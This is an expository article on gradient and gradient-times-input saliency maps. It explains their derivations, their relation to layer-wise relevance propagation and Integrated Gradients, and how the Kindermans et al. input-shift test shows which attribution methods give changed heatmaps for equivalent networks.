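# Gradient and gradient-times-input saliency for neural networks: what they measure and how they fail

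## What gradient saliency and gradient times input compute

A saliency map is a set of scores meant to show how much each part of an input mattered to a neural network's prediction. The parts are pixels in a photograph and words in a sentence. For photographs, people usually draw the map as a heatmap. Engineers use saliency maps to check whether a classifier responds to the object in a picture or to its background, and a doctor could use one to see which part of a scan led to a suggested diagnosis. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to produce these maps, and the two simplest are based on the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input. The raw gradient, which many papers call the vanilla gradient or the sensitivity map, is that derivative. Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the input's values, feature by feature.

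Both scores take very little compute, and both have well-documented faults. For instance, the maps tend to look noisy, and a feature can score zero just because the output is flat around the input. Other faults affect only one of the two scores, so it helps to be exact about what each one computes.

### The network as a function

A neural network is treated here as a function that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, the features, and returns one number for each class it can choose. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The function is a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. In the networks discussed here, the most common nonlinear function is the rectified linear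 unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is active if its sum, including the bias, is positive; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero.

The last layer of a classifier produces a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, the logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

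Anyone who wants a gradient map has to decide whether to differentiate the logit or the probability, and the choice matters. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

so the gradient of one class's probability contains the gradients of all the others. A pixel can score highly for "cat" only because it bears on "dog". Most later work on image networks uses the logit, and below $f(x)$ stands for the logit of whichever class is under study.

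Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training to find how the error would change with each weight, also computes these derivatives. It starts at the output and applies the chain rule backwards, layer by layer. Continuing past the first layer's weights to the input gives the derivative with respect to each input feature. Backpropagation multiplies the backward signal by the weight at a weighted sum, passes it unchanged through an active ReLU, and stops it at an inactive one. At a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest of a group of neighbouring values, the signal goes to the position that held the largest value. One forward and one backward pass give all 150,528 derivatives, whereas a method that blanks out one feature at a time needs a new forward pass for every feature.

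### The raw gradient

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed the gradient as an explanation of single predictions. Their complaint was that existing tools ranked features for a whole data set at once, whereas someone using a model often wants to know why it gave this label to this case. Among classifiers, they wrote, only decision trees offered that. For a problem with two classes they defined the explanation vector of a data point as the gradient, at that point, of the predicted probability of the positive class. The sign of an entry indicates whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size indicates by how much. (For several classes their definition differentiates the probability that the label is *not* the predicted one, which flips the signs.)

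Baehrens and colleagues' largest example came from drug discovery. A classifier used counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations, and they computed the gradient for each of 4,512 test compounds. When they ranked the substructures by average gradient, nine of the ten that chemists already knew to be toxic came near the top, and the five known to counteract toxicity had an average rank of 138 out of 142. A smaller finding supports looking at single predictions, because one ranking for the whole data set would have hidden it. Epoxide groups had positive gradients in almost all the ordinary compounds that contain them, but slightly negative gradients in steroids, which toxicologists had already established are immune to the toxic effect of epoxides.

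Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) extended gradient saliency to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They argued that when the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$, the size of each weight shows the importance of its pixel. Near a given image $I_0$, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates a deep network's score by such a sum, with the derivatives of $S_c$ at $I_0$ as the weights. They also interpreted the size of the derivative as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most.

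To turn the derivatives into a picture, Simonyan and colleagues took their absolute values and kept the largest of the three colour channels for each pixel. A pixel with derivatives 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 gets the value 0.5. Because the sign is lost, the map no longer shows whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the class score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, add up the three absolute values instead, which gives the same pixel the value 0.8. Two published "gradient maps" of the same image can therefore differ even when the gradient is identical.

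Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the logit rather than the probability. They explained this choice when describing a related method, which generates an image that maximises a class's score. An optimiser can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' scores. They also tried maximising the probability and found the resulting images less clear.

They also showed that the maps carry some information about where an object is. They used the most and least salient pixels to start a colour-based segmentation of the image, drew a box around the largest connected region, and entered the result in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in image recognition. The error was 46.4%, which is respectable for a method trained only on class labels. The winner, which had trained on object locations, reached 29.9%. However, much of the method's accuracy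 came from the segmentation step, and locating an object with a map does not establish which of its pixels the network relied on.

### Gradient times input

The linear example that Simonyan and colleagues began with scores a pixel by its weight alone, regardless of the pixel's value in the image. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) multiplied the gradient by the input. The paper is about their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, and it presents gradient times input mainly as a method to compare DeepLIFT against.

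Part of their motive was visual. The product gave maps that looked substantially better than the gradient's absolute value, on a network for 64-by-64-pixel images. They also gave it a meaning. By the first-order Taylor expansion, setting feature $i$ to zero and leaving the others alone should give an output of about

$$f(x_1, \dots, 0, \dots, x_d) \approx f(x) - x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

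so $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ estimates how far the output would fall if the feature were zero. Running the network again with the feature at zero gives the true fall, a score that Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call Occlusion-1. They point out that the true fall equals $x_i$ times the *average* derivative as the feature moves from zero to its actual value. Gradient times input uses the derivative at the end of that journey in place of the average. This is harmless if the function is straight along the way. If it bends, the estimate can be badly off, because the step from a feature's value down to zero is not a small one.

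Researchers disagree about how much multiplying the gradient by the input changes. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024), which trains image networks to reproduce saliency maps, treats gradient times input as resting on the same principles as the gradient, with sharper maps as the benefit. Ancona and colleagues doubt the argument from sharpness because nobody had established how much of it came from the photograph itself. They think the multiplication has a deeper justification, and their position is stronger because the two scores can rank the same features in opposite order.

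### Sensitivity and attribution

Their example is a model of investments. Someone puts $x_1$ dollars into one fund and $x_2$ into another, and the capital after ten years is

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar would grow more in the second fund. But if the investor had put 100,000 dollars in the first fund and 1,000 in the second, most of the final capital of 115,000 dollars would come from the first. The first fund would supply 105,000 dollars and the second 10,000. These amounts are gradient times input. (Ancona and colleagues mistakenly print 1,000 for the second amount, but their total requires 10,000.)

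The raw gradient measures sensitivity, which is how the output would change if a feature changed a little. Attribution is how much of the output's value each feature supplied. Attribution scores have to be in the units of the output, which are dollars in the example, while the gradient is in dollars per dollar. Designers of adversarial images need sensitivities because they want to alter a prediction with the least possible change to the input. Explaining a prediction already made usually requires attributions.

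In a linear model $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, gradient times input gives the second kind of answer exactly. Each feature's score is $w_i x_i$, which is how much the output drops when that feature is set to zero, whatever the other features' values. The scores add up to $f(x) - b$, the output minus the output for an all-zero input. The only open question is whether zero is the right stand-in for a feature's absence. Ancona and colleagues proved that on a linear model, gradient times input, Occlusion-1 and three more elaborate methods all give these same scores.

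Multiplying coefficients by feature values is older than the deep-learning papers. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) observes that people who work with linear models routinely inspect these products to debug a prediction. Since a network's gradient is the natural counterpart of the coefficients, the paper calls gradient times input a reasonable place to start. A year earlier, the same three authors had written that practitioners inspect the coefficients, without mentioning the products. People do both, to answer different questions.

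Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity scores "local" and attribution scores "global". But *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), uses "local" for any method that explains one prediction at a time, and the methods it calls local include most of those that Ancona and colleagues call global.

### ReLU networks and the missing bias

A deep network built from weighted sums and ReLUs equals a linear function plus a constant near almost every input $x$, although it is not linear overall. If none of the sums entering the ReLUs is exactly zero at $x$, then no unit switches on or off within a small neighbourhood of $x$. Each ReLU either copies its input throughout that neighbourhood or outputs zero throughout it, which makes the whole network linear up to a constant there. The exceptions are inputs on the boundaries between patterns of active units, and these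 boundaries have zero volume.

The constant deserves a closer look. Consider a network with two hidden layers. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the weight matrices, $v$ the weights of the output, $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ the biases, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Then

$$f(x) = v^\top D_2\big(W_2 D_1(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3$$

and multiplying out gives

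$$f(x) = \big(v^\top D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1\big)\,x \;+\; v^\top D_2 W_2 D_1 b_1 + v^\top D_2 b_2 + b_3$$

The row vector in the first bracket is the gradient of $f$ at $x$, because the matrices $D_1$ and $D_2$ do not change nearby. The first term is therefore the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. Everything after it comes from biases, each multiplied by the weights of the active paths that lead from it to the output. That multiplier is the derivative of the output with respect to the bias, so for any number of layers

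$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}$$

The appendix of *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) gives the same expansion for three hidden layers. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) gave the general statement in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* and called its two sets of terms together "full-gradients".

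A network with a single unit is enough to see what happens. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

and take the input (2, 1). The sum inside is 2, the unit is active, and the output is 2. Both derivatives are 1, so the gradient-times-input scores are 2 and 1. They add up to 3. The output is 2, and the missing −1 is the bias, which also has a derivative of 1. At the input (0.2, 0.3) the unit is inactive, and the output, both scores and the bias term are all zero. The bias has not changed, but its contribution has.

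The bias term, −1, is the value that the linear piece of the function around (2, 1) would have at the origin if it extended that far. The function bends before it gets there, so the network's output for a blank input is $f(0, 0) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$, whereas in the linear model that output was equal to the bias. The scores therefore don't sum to the output (2) or to the output minus the output at zero (also 2).

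If a ReLU network has no biases, the second sum is zero and the scores add up to the output exactly. This can also be proved by scaling the input. Multiplying the input by a positive number $k$ multiplies every sum in the network by $k$ and switches no unit on or off, so $f(kx) = k f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ gives $\sum_i x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i = f(x)$. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) calls such models zero-bias networks and also notes that the input scores generally account for the whole class score only in these networks.

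Most networks in use do have biases, including some that don't appear in the list of parameters. Many contain batch normalisation, a layer that subtracts an average and divides by a spread. After training, both are stored constants, and they act as biases too. Srinivas and Fleuret found that in practical networks these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. They don't report how large the total bias term becomes, but for any prediction it equals the logit minus the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checked this identity numerically, and the two sides agreed to within about 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. The network must be in evaluation mode for this check, because in training mode dropout switches units off at random, and the forward pass and the gradient may then belong to different networks.

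For activation functions other than the ReLU, the formula holds only because the bias term is defined to include whatever the gradient doesn't explain. Srinivas and Fleuret replace a smooth function $\sigma(z)$ with its tangent, $\sigma'(z)\,z$ plus a remainder, and count the remainder as another implicit bias. Products also keep the scores from adding up to the output. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), gradient times input gives each feature a score of 1, so the scores sum to 2, but the output is 1. The same problem occurs in transformers, the networks behind current language models, because they multiply activations by one another.

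Srinivas and Fleuret's method, FullGrad, adds maps of the bias terms in each convolutional layer to the gradient-times-input map to include what the inputs alone leave out. The combined map is not an exact account, however, because according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the implementation takes absolute values, rescales the maps, enlarges the coarser ones to the size of the image and drops the biases of the fully connected layers.

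### The equivalence with layer-wise relevance propagation

Gradient times input also turned out to be an existing method in another form. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, does not mention derivatives. It takes the output score, calls it relevance, and hands it back through the network layer by layer. In the basic version a unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ divides it among the units $i$ below in proportion to what each contributed to its sum:

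$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j} + b_j}\,R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$. The denominator $z_j$ is the full sum that unit $j$ receives, including the bias. Implementations add a small number $\epsilon$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by a value close to zero.

Shrikumar and colleagues proved that on ReLU networks this procedure ends in gradient times input, and Ancona and colleagues credit Kindermans, Müller and Schütt (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, with a proof of the same relation. The argument goes by induction from the output down. Suppose the relevance of each unit in a layer is its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to it, $R_j = a_j\,\partial f/\partial a_j$. Putting this into the rule gives

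$$R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{a_j}{z_j}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

The ratio $a_j/z_j$ is 1 for an active ReLU, where $a_j = z_j$, and 0 for an inactive one, where $a_j = 0$. In both cases it equals the derivative of the ReLU, so the sum is the chain rule for $\partial f/\partial a_i$. The property therefore also holds at the next layer down, and at the input it becomes $R_i = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$.

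The proof uses four conditions:

- The activation functions must satisfy $\sigma(z)/z = \sigma'(z)$, as the ReLU does. Shrikumar and colleagues state the condition as piecewise linearity, which is a little too generous. A unit that clips its input at 1 is piecewise linear, but for an input of 2 its slope is 0 and the ratio is ½.
- The biases must be in the denominators.
- The stabiliser $\epsilon$ must be small enough to ignore.
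- The relevance at the top must start as the logit, before any softmax or sigmoid.

Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence only for bias-free ReLU networks, but the proofs also cover networks with biases. In the one-unit example, LRP divides the output of 2 into 2·2/2 = 2 for the first feature, 1·2/2 = 1 for the second and −1 for the bias, the same figures as before. If a network has no biases, all the relevance reaches the inputs.

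Outside these conditions, the methods give different scores. Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP with the $\epsilon$ rule always equals the input times a modified gradient, in which $\sigma(z)/z$ replaces each activation function's derivative. For the hyperbolic tangent, which is zero at zero, this ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$ and stays bounded. For the sigmoid, which equals ½ at zero, the ratio grows without limit in magnitude as $z$ approaches 0, and in their experiments the scores were concentrated on a few features. Most LRP today uses other rules or an $\epsilon$ that is not negligible. The literature now usually calls the basic rule LRP-0, as in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023). Results about gradient times input apply to this rule on ReLU networks, but not automatically to other rules or activations.

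### Baselines, completeness and Integrated Gradients

Measuring what a feature contributed to a network's output requires a comparison with the output without that feature. Most networks have no way to leave a feature out, so an attribution method substitutes another value. The baseline $x'$, or reference point, is the input that stands for "feature absent". Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition and, for text, an all-zero vector in place of the vector that represents each word. Gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of zero, although the baseline doesn't appear in its formula.

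An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), completeness is appealing because each score can then be read as a share of the change in the output, and the shares account for all of it. Completeness alone is a weak requirement, since a method that divided $f(x) - f(x')$ equally among all the features would satisfy it but be useless. Gradient times input satisfies completeness on linear models and on bias-free ReLU networks, but it can fail with a single bias, as the one-unit example shows.

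Implementation invariance requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions, even if their internals differ. The raw gradient and gradient times input both satisfy it, because a derivative depends only on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that DeepLIFT and LRP violate it, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the claim. Whether LRP violates it on ReLU networks depends on whether its denominators include the biases, which reconciles the claim with the equivalence just described. Without the biases, LRP on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at (2, 1) divides the output of 2 in the ratio 2 to 1, giving 4/3 and 2/3. Now build the same function in two steps, first $p = x_1 - 1$ and $q = x_2$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(p + q)$. Both $p$ and $q$ equal 1, so LRP divides the output evenly and the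 features receive 1 and 1. With the biases in the denominators, both constructions give 2 and 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to have both properties. The method goes from the baseline to the input along a straight line, averages the gradient on the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

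Completeness follows from the chain rule. The scores' integrands add up to the derivative of $f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ with respect to $\alpha$, and integrating that derivative from 0 to 1 gives $f(x) - f(x')$. This requires $f$ to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, as ReLU networks are. Implementation invariance holds because the formula contains only gradients of $f$. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line, computing one gradient at each point. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) contains the first version, for images that brighten step by step from black. Economists had the formula long before, as the Aumann–Shapley rule for dividing a shared cost.

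In the one-unit example with a zero baseline, the line runs through the points $(2\alpha, \alpha)$. The unit is inactive until $3\alpha$ reaches 1 and active for the remaining two thirds of the line, so the average gradient is 2/3 for each feature. The Integrated Gradients scores are therefore 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to 2. The gradient-times-input scores are 2 and 1, so Integrated Gradients has divided the bias of −1 between the features in proportion to their size. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient is constant along the line from zero to $x$, so Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores as gradient times input.

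Scores that satisfy completeness still depend on the baseline, and different scores can each be correct for their own baseline. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey compute scores of ½ and ½ from the baseline (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from the baseline (1, 0), because only the second feature changes along that path.

Completeness can also make a method rank features differently at points where the same linear formula applies. Srinivas and Fleuret consider a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both exceed 1. Integrated Gradients from zero gives the features scores of 10 and 6 at (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The second feature ranks higher at (1.5, 1.5), even though the output is three times as sensitive to the first feature at both points. The rankings differ because a different share of each path from zero lies in the region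 where both features are at most 1.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no map with one score per feature can both determine the output and stay constant wherever the network's linear formula stays constant. Even a linear model in $d$ features has $d + 1$ parameters, too many for $d$ scores to represent. The raw gradient stays constant within a linear region but omits the bias. Integrated Gradients accounts for the output, but its scores can vary within a region. In a network with biases, gradient times input has neither property. Its scores change with $x$ inside a single linear region, and two networks that differ only in a bias can have identical scores but different outputs.

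## The constant-shift test of Kindermans and colleagues

Two networks can also give the same output for every picture but have different gradient-times-input scores, because the pictures are encoded as different numbers for each network. An image file usually stores brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programmers convert it to a more convenient range before training. One programmer may set black to 0 and white to 1, while another sets black to −1 and white to 0. The picture is the same either way, and a network can compensate for the difference with its biases.

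Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) proposed a test of saliency methods in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a deep network, so they compared maps with each other. They built two networks that make the same predictions from differently encoded images and checked whether a saliency method gives the same map for both. Their general requirement, which they called input invariance, is that a saliency method should respond to a transformation of the input only as the model does. A transformation that does not change the predictions should therefore not change the map.

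### Shifting the input and correcting the bias

Let $m$ be a fixed vector with one entry per feature, and add it to every input, so that $x$ becomes $x + m$. A first-layer unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ used to compute $w \cdot x + b$. On the shifted input its sum is off by $w \cdot m$, which is the same amount for every image. Replacing the bias by $b' = b - w \cdot m$ therefore restores the old sum exactly:

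$$w \cdot (x + m) + b' = w \cdot x + w \cdot m + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b$$

With this correction in every first-layer unit, the later layers receive the same values as before and need no change. If $f$ is the original network and $\tilde f$ the corrected one, then $\tilde f(x + m) = f(x)$ for every $x$.

Differentiating both sides of that equation gives

$$\frac{\partial \tilde f}{\partial x_i}(x + m) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

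so the raw gradient passes the test, whatever $m$ is. Gradient times input does not, because the second factor has changed:

$$(x_i + m_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) + m_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

The extra term is the shift multiplied by the gradient, so it is zero only for features where the shift or the gradient is zero.

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ shows how much this can matter. At the input (1, 0), the output is 3, the gradient is (3, −2), and gradient times input gives scores of 3 and 0. Shifting both features by −1 changes the input to (0, −1) and the bias from 0 to $0 - (3 \cdot (-1) + (-2) \cdot (-1)) = 1$. The output is still $3 \cdot 0 - 2 \cdot (-1) + 1 = 3$, and the gradient is still (3, −2), but gradient times input now gives scores of 0 and 2. All the credit has moved from the first feature to the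 second, although the case and the prediction are the same.

The scores also add up to 2 instead of 3, and the new bias accounts for the difference. Gradient times input is complete for a ReLU network without biases, but this construction generally adds biases, so completeness is no longer guaranteed.

The second pair of scores, 0 and 2, is correct for the baseline (1, 1), just as the first pair, 3 and 0, is correct for (0, 0). In the new encoding, zero stands for what used to be 1. Setting both features to 1 in the original model gives an output of 1. The actual output is 2 higher, and the second feature accounts for all of that difference because the first was already 1. The example shows that someone who uses gradient times input gets the baseline from whoever wrote the preprocessing code, who probably chose it for unrelated reasons.

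Input invariance is also a separate requirement from implementation invariance, which requires a method to give the same map for networks that compute the same function. Gradient times input is implementation invariant. Kindermans and colleagues describe their two networks as having an identical $f(x)$, which is a little loose, because the networks generally return different outputs for the same input. In the example, the original model returns 2 at (0, −1) and the shifted one returns 3. They agree only on corresponding inputs, where the shifted model receives the shifted copy of the original model's input, so an implementation-invariant method can still give them different maps.

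### The experiment on handwritten digits

Kindermans and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units each for ten passes through the data, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, which shifted the values to between −1 and 0. The second network is the first with its biases corrected for this shift, so it needed no training and necessarily has the same accuracy, 98.3%. They drew each method's heatmap for the same digit in both networks and looked for differences.

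The raw gradient gave identical heatmaps. So did Guided Backprop and PatternNet, which the paper groups under "signal" methods. Guided Backprop is backpropagation with an extra rule at each ReLU that discards negative signals on the way back. PatternNet replaces the weights in the backward pass with patterns estimated from the data. Kindermans and colleagues say the heatmaps match because all three methods depend only on the weights or patterns. Strictly, the methods also depend on which units are active, but the bias correction leaves that unchanged too.

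Gradient times input gave different heatmaps for the two encodings. MNIST digits are white on black, so in the first encoding the background is 0 and only the digit can receive a score. In the second encoding the background is −1 and the fully white parts of the digit are 0, so the scores move from the digit to its surroundings.

In the tests by Kindermans and colleagues, Integrated Gradients failed with a baseline image of zeros and passed with one filled with the lowest pixel value in the data set, which is black in both encodings. The black baseline shifts by −1 along with the digit, so the difference between each pixel and its baseline value stays the same, as do the gradients along the path. (*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* uses the term affine scale invariance for the general property, in which input, baseline and model all change together.) In the two-feature example,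 if both features range from 0 to 1, this baseline goes from 0 to −1 and the scores stay at 3 and 0.

The method failed when the zero image was the baseline. The first network's lowest pixel value is 0, so its two baselines are the same image. For the second network, an image of zeros is entirely white. The method therefore compares the digit with a black image for the first network and a white one for the second, which explains the different maps.

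Deep Taylor Decomposition gave a similar split. It hands relevance back through the layers as LRP does, but measures the inputs of each unit from a root point $x_0$, which plays the part of the baseline. In the paper's notation, a unit with relevance $s$ passes down

$$\frac{w \odot (x - x_0)}{w^\top x}\,s$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With a root point of zero, this is the basic LRP rule without the bias in the denominator, and it failed. In the two-feature example it gives 3 and 0 before the shift. Afterwards the two contributions are 0 and 2, and dividing the output of 3 in that ratio gives 0 and 3.

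PatternAttribution, a method related to PatternNet, uses the root point $x_0 = x - a\,w^\top x$, which passed the test. Here $a$ is a direction estimated from the data. Substituting this root point into the rule cancels $w^\top x$ and leaves $(w \odot a)\,s$, where the pixel values no longer appear. For a linear unit, $a$ comes from the covariance between the inputs and the unit's output, which does not change when a constant is added to the inputs.

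Kindermans and colleagues conclude that PatternAttribution is invariant by construction, but this is slightly too strong. Their formula for a unit followed by a ReLU subtracts a product of two averages, one over the inputs that activate the unit and the other over all inputs, so an added constant does not cancel exactly. The invariance is exact for linear units, or if the second network reuses the directions estimated for the first. The published heatmaps for the two networks are identical.

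SmoothGrad, which averages a method's maps over many noisy copies of the input, had the same result as the method it averaged. It passed when applied to the raw gradient, Guided Backprop, PatternAttribution and Integrated Gradients with the black baseline, and failed when applied to gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with the zero baseline. This is because adding noise to the shifted image gives the same image as shifting a noisy copy of the original. If both networks use the same noise, the averages therefore agree whenever the individual maps do. With fresh noise for each network, the averages would differ by sampling error even for a method that passes.

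### The checkerboard and the cat

The bias correction works for any fixed vector, so the shift can vary from pixel to pixel and can itself be a picture. Kindermans and colleagues added a faint image of checkered boxes to every digit and corrected the biases to match. The predictions stayed the same, but a checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps of gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with either baseline, even the black one.

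Integrated Gradients with the black baseline fails here because the baseline uses one value, the lowest pixel value, for the whole image. It can therefore match a uniform shift but not one that varies across pixels. In the two-feature example, suppose the shift adds 1 to the second feature only. The input (1, 0) becomes (1, 1) and the bias becomes 2, which keeps the output at 3. The lowest value in the data is still 0, so the baseline stays at (0, 0). The scores change from 3 and 0 to 3 and −2 only because the shift raised the second feature above the baseline.

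The second demonstration started from the desired explanation and worked backwards. Kindermans and colleagues drew a cat by hand and looked for a shift that would make the cat appear as the explanation of a digit. If $\hat s$ is the desired map and $x$ the chosen digit, gradient times input on the shifted image must satisfy

$$(x + m) \odot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x) = \hat s$$

and solving for the shift gives

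$$m = \frac{\hat s}{\partial f/\partial x} - x$$

with the division done pixel by pixel. The recipe also produces the earlier example. To give the features scores of 0 and 2 at the input (1, 0), where the gradient is (3, −2), the shift must be $0/3 - 1 = -1$ for the first feature and $2/(-2) - 0 = -1$ for the second.

Unmodified, the formula would replace the entire map, and the heatmap would show only the cat. It can also produce very large shifts where the gradient is small. Kindermans and colleagues therefore clipped each entry of $m$ to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stays visible.

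The cat remains visible after clipping because the scores along its lines stay positive. Suppose the desired map is positive on those lines and zero elsewhere. A background pixel on one of the lines has $x_i = 0$, so its shift is $\hat s_i$ divided by the gradient. With a desired score of 0.4 and a gradient of −2, the shift is −0.2, which is within the limits, and the pixel gets exactly 0.4. With a gradient of 0.5, the shift would be 0.8. Clipping reduces it to 0.3, and the pixel gets 0.15. This score is smaller than desired but still positive, because the shift always has the same sign as the gradient. Raw gradients on neighbouring pixels often have opposite signs and tend to look like speckle, but here the shift turns them into connected lines of positive scores.

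A background pixel away from the cat gets a shift of zero and a score of zero. At a fully white digit pixel away from the cat, the formula requires a shift of −1 to erase the score, but the actual shift is only −0.3, so the pixel keeps 70% of its original score. The heatmap therefore shows both the cat and a somewhat weakened digit.

The formula is for gradient times input, but the cat was also visible in the heatmaps of LRP and of Integrated Gradients with either baseline. Those methods compare the shifted image with a reference that does not contain the cat, so they include the cat in the digit's contribution. Among the attribution methods, only PatternAttribution was unaffected.

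| Method | −1 on every pixel | Checkerboard or cat |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | same map | same map |
| Guided Backprop | same map | same map |
| PatternNet | same map | same map |
| Gradient times input | different map | different map |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | different map | different map |
| Integrated Gradients, lowest-pixel baseline | same map | different map |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, LRP root | different map | different map |
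| Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution root | same map | same map |

The published heatmaps for the checkerboard and the cat cover only the attribution methods (the last five rows). The other three entries in that column follow from the bias construction, provided PatternNet keeps the same patterns.

The attack requires control of both the preprocessing and the first-layer biases, and the shift is made for one chosen digit. Every other digit gets the same faint cat in its pixels but has a different gradient, so the signs no longer match everywhere and the cat should look broken in the heatmap. Kindermans and colleagues also expect that a person looking at the heatmap would notice a cat. They are more worried about audio and language models, whose maps people cannot easily check by eye, and about misleading maps that nobody intended. The unintended case is more realistic, because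 an ordinary choice of encoding is enough to cause it.

### The mistaken report that raw gradients fail

The vanilla gradient's explanation does not change in this test, because it is the gradient itself, which is the same for both networks. Many readers nevertheless know the paper as proof that gradient maps as such are unreliable. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes the construction correctly and notes that the gradients are the same. It then adds, "But the explanations changed", and lists the methods examined as DeepLIFT, the vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients. This wrongly implies that the vanilla gradient's explanation changed. The paper also did not test DeepLIFT.

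Some of the paper's wording makes this mistake easy to make. The abstract refers to "numerous methods" that attribute incorrectly, and the passage on the cat describes all methods except PatternAttribution as failing, which in context means all the attribution methods in that figure. Anyone who reads that sentence alone, or who uses "gradient-based" for everything from the raw gradient to Integrated Gradients, will draw the wrong conclusion.

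*A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) correctly states that gradient and signal methods are input invariant, while some attribution methods, such as Integrated Gradients, are not. However, it introduces input invariance with the example of moving an object across an image, after which the highlighted region should move too. That is a different property, because the shift in this test changes the pixels' values without moving anything in the image.

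The raw gradient passes the test, which shows that it lacks one specific fault but not that its maps are any good. A method that returned a blank map for every image would also pass.

### How far the evidence reaches

Google's research page lists the paper as a contribution to a 2017 workshop at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, and it appeared again in 2019 as a chapter of the book *Explainable AI*. Its only evidence about shifts is heatmaps of MNIST digits, made with one trained network and modified copies of it. The paper also uses a larger network, VGG16, with ordinary photographs, but only to illustrate that two baselines give different maps. In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out that Kindermans and colleagues judged invariance only by eye.

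This limitation matters less for the raw gradient and gradient times input than it would in most experiments, because the derivation shows that the first passes the test and the second fails it for any data set. The heatmaps don't show how large the effect usually is. The paper doesn't report, for example, how many of the hundred highest-scoring pixels remain in the top hundred after a shift.

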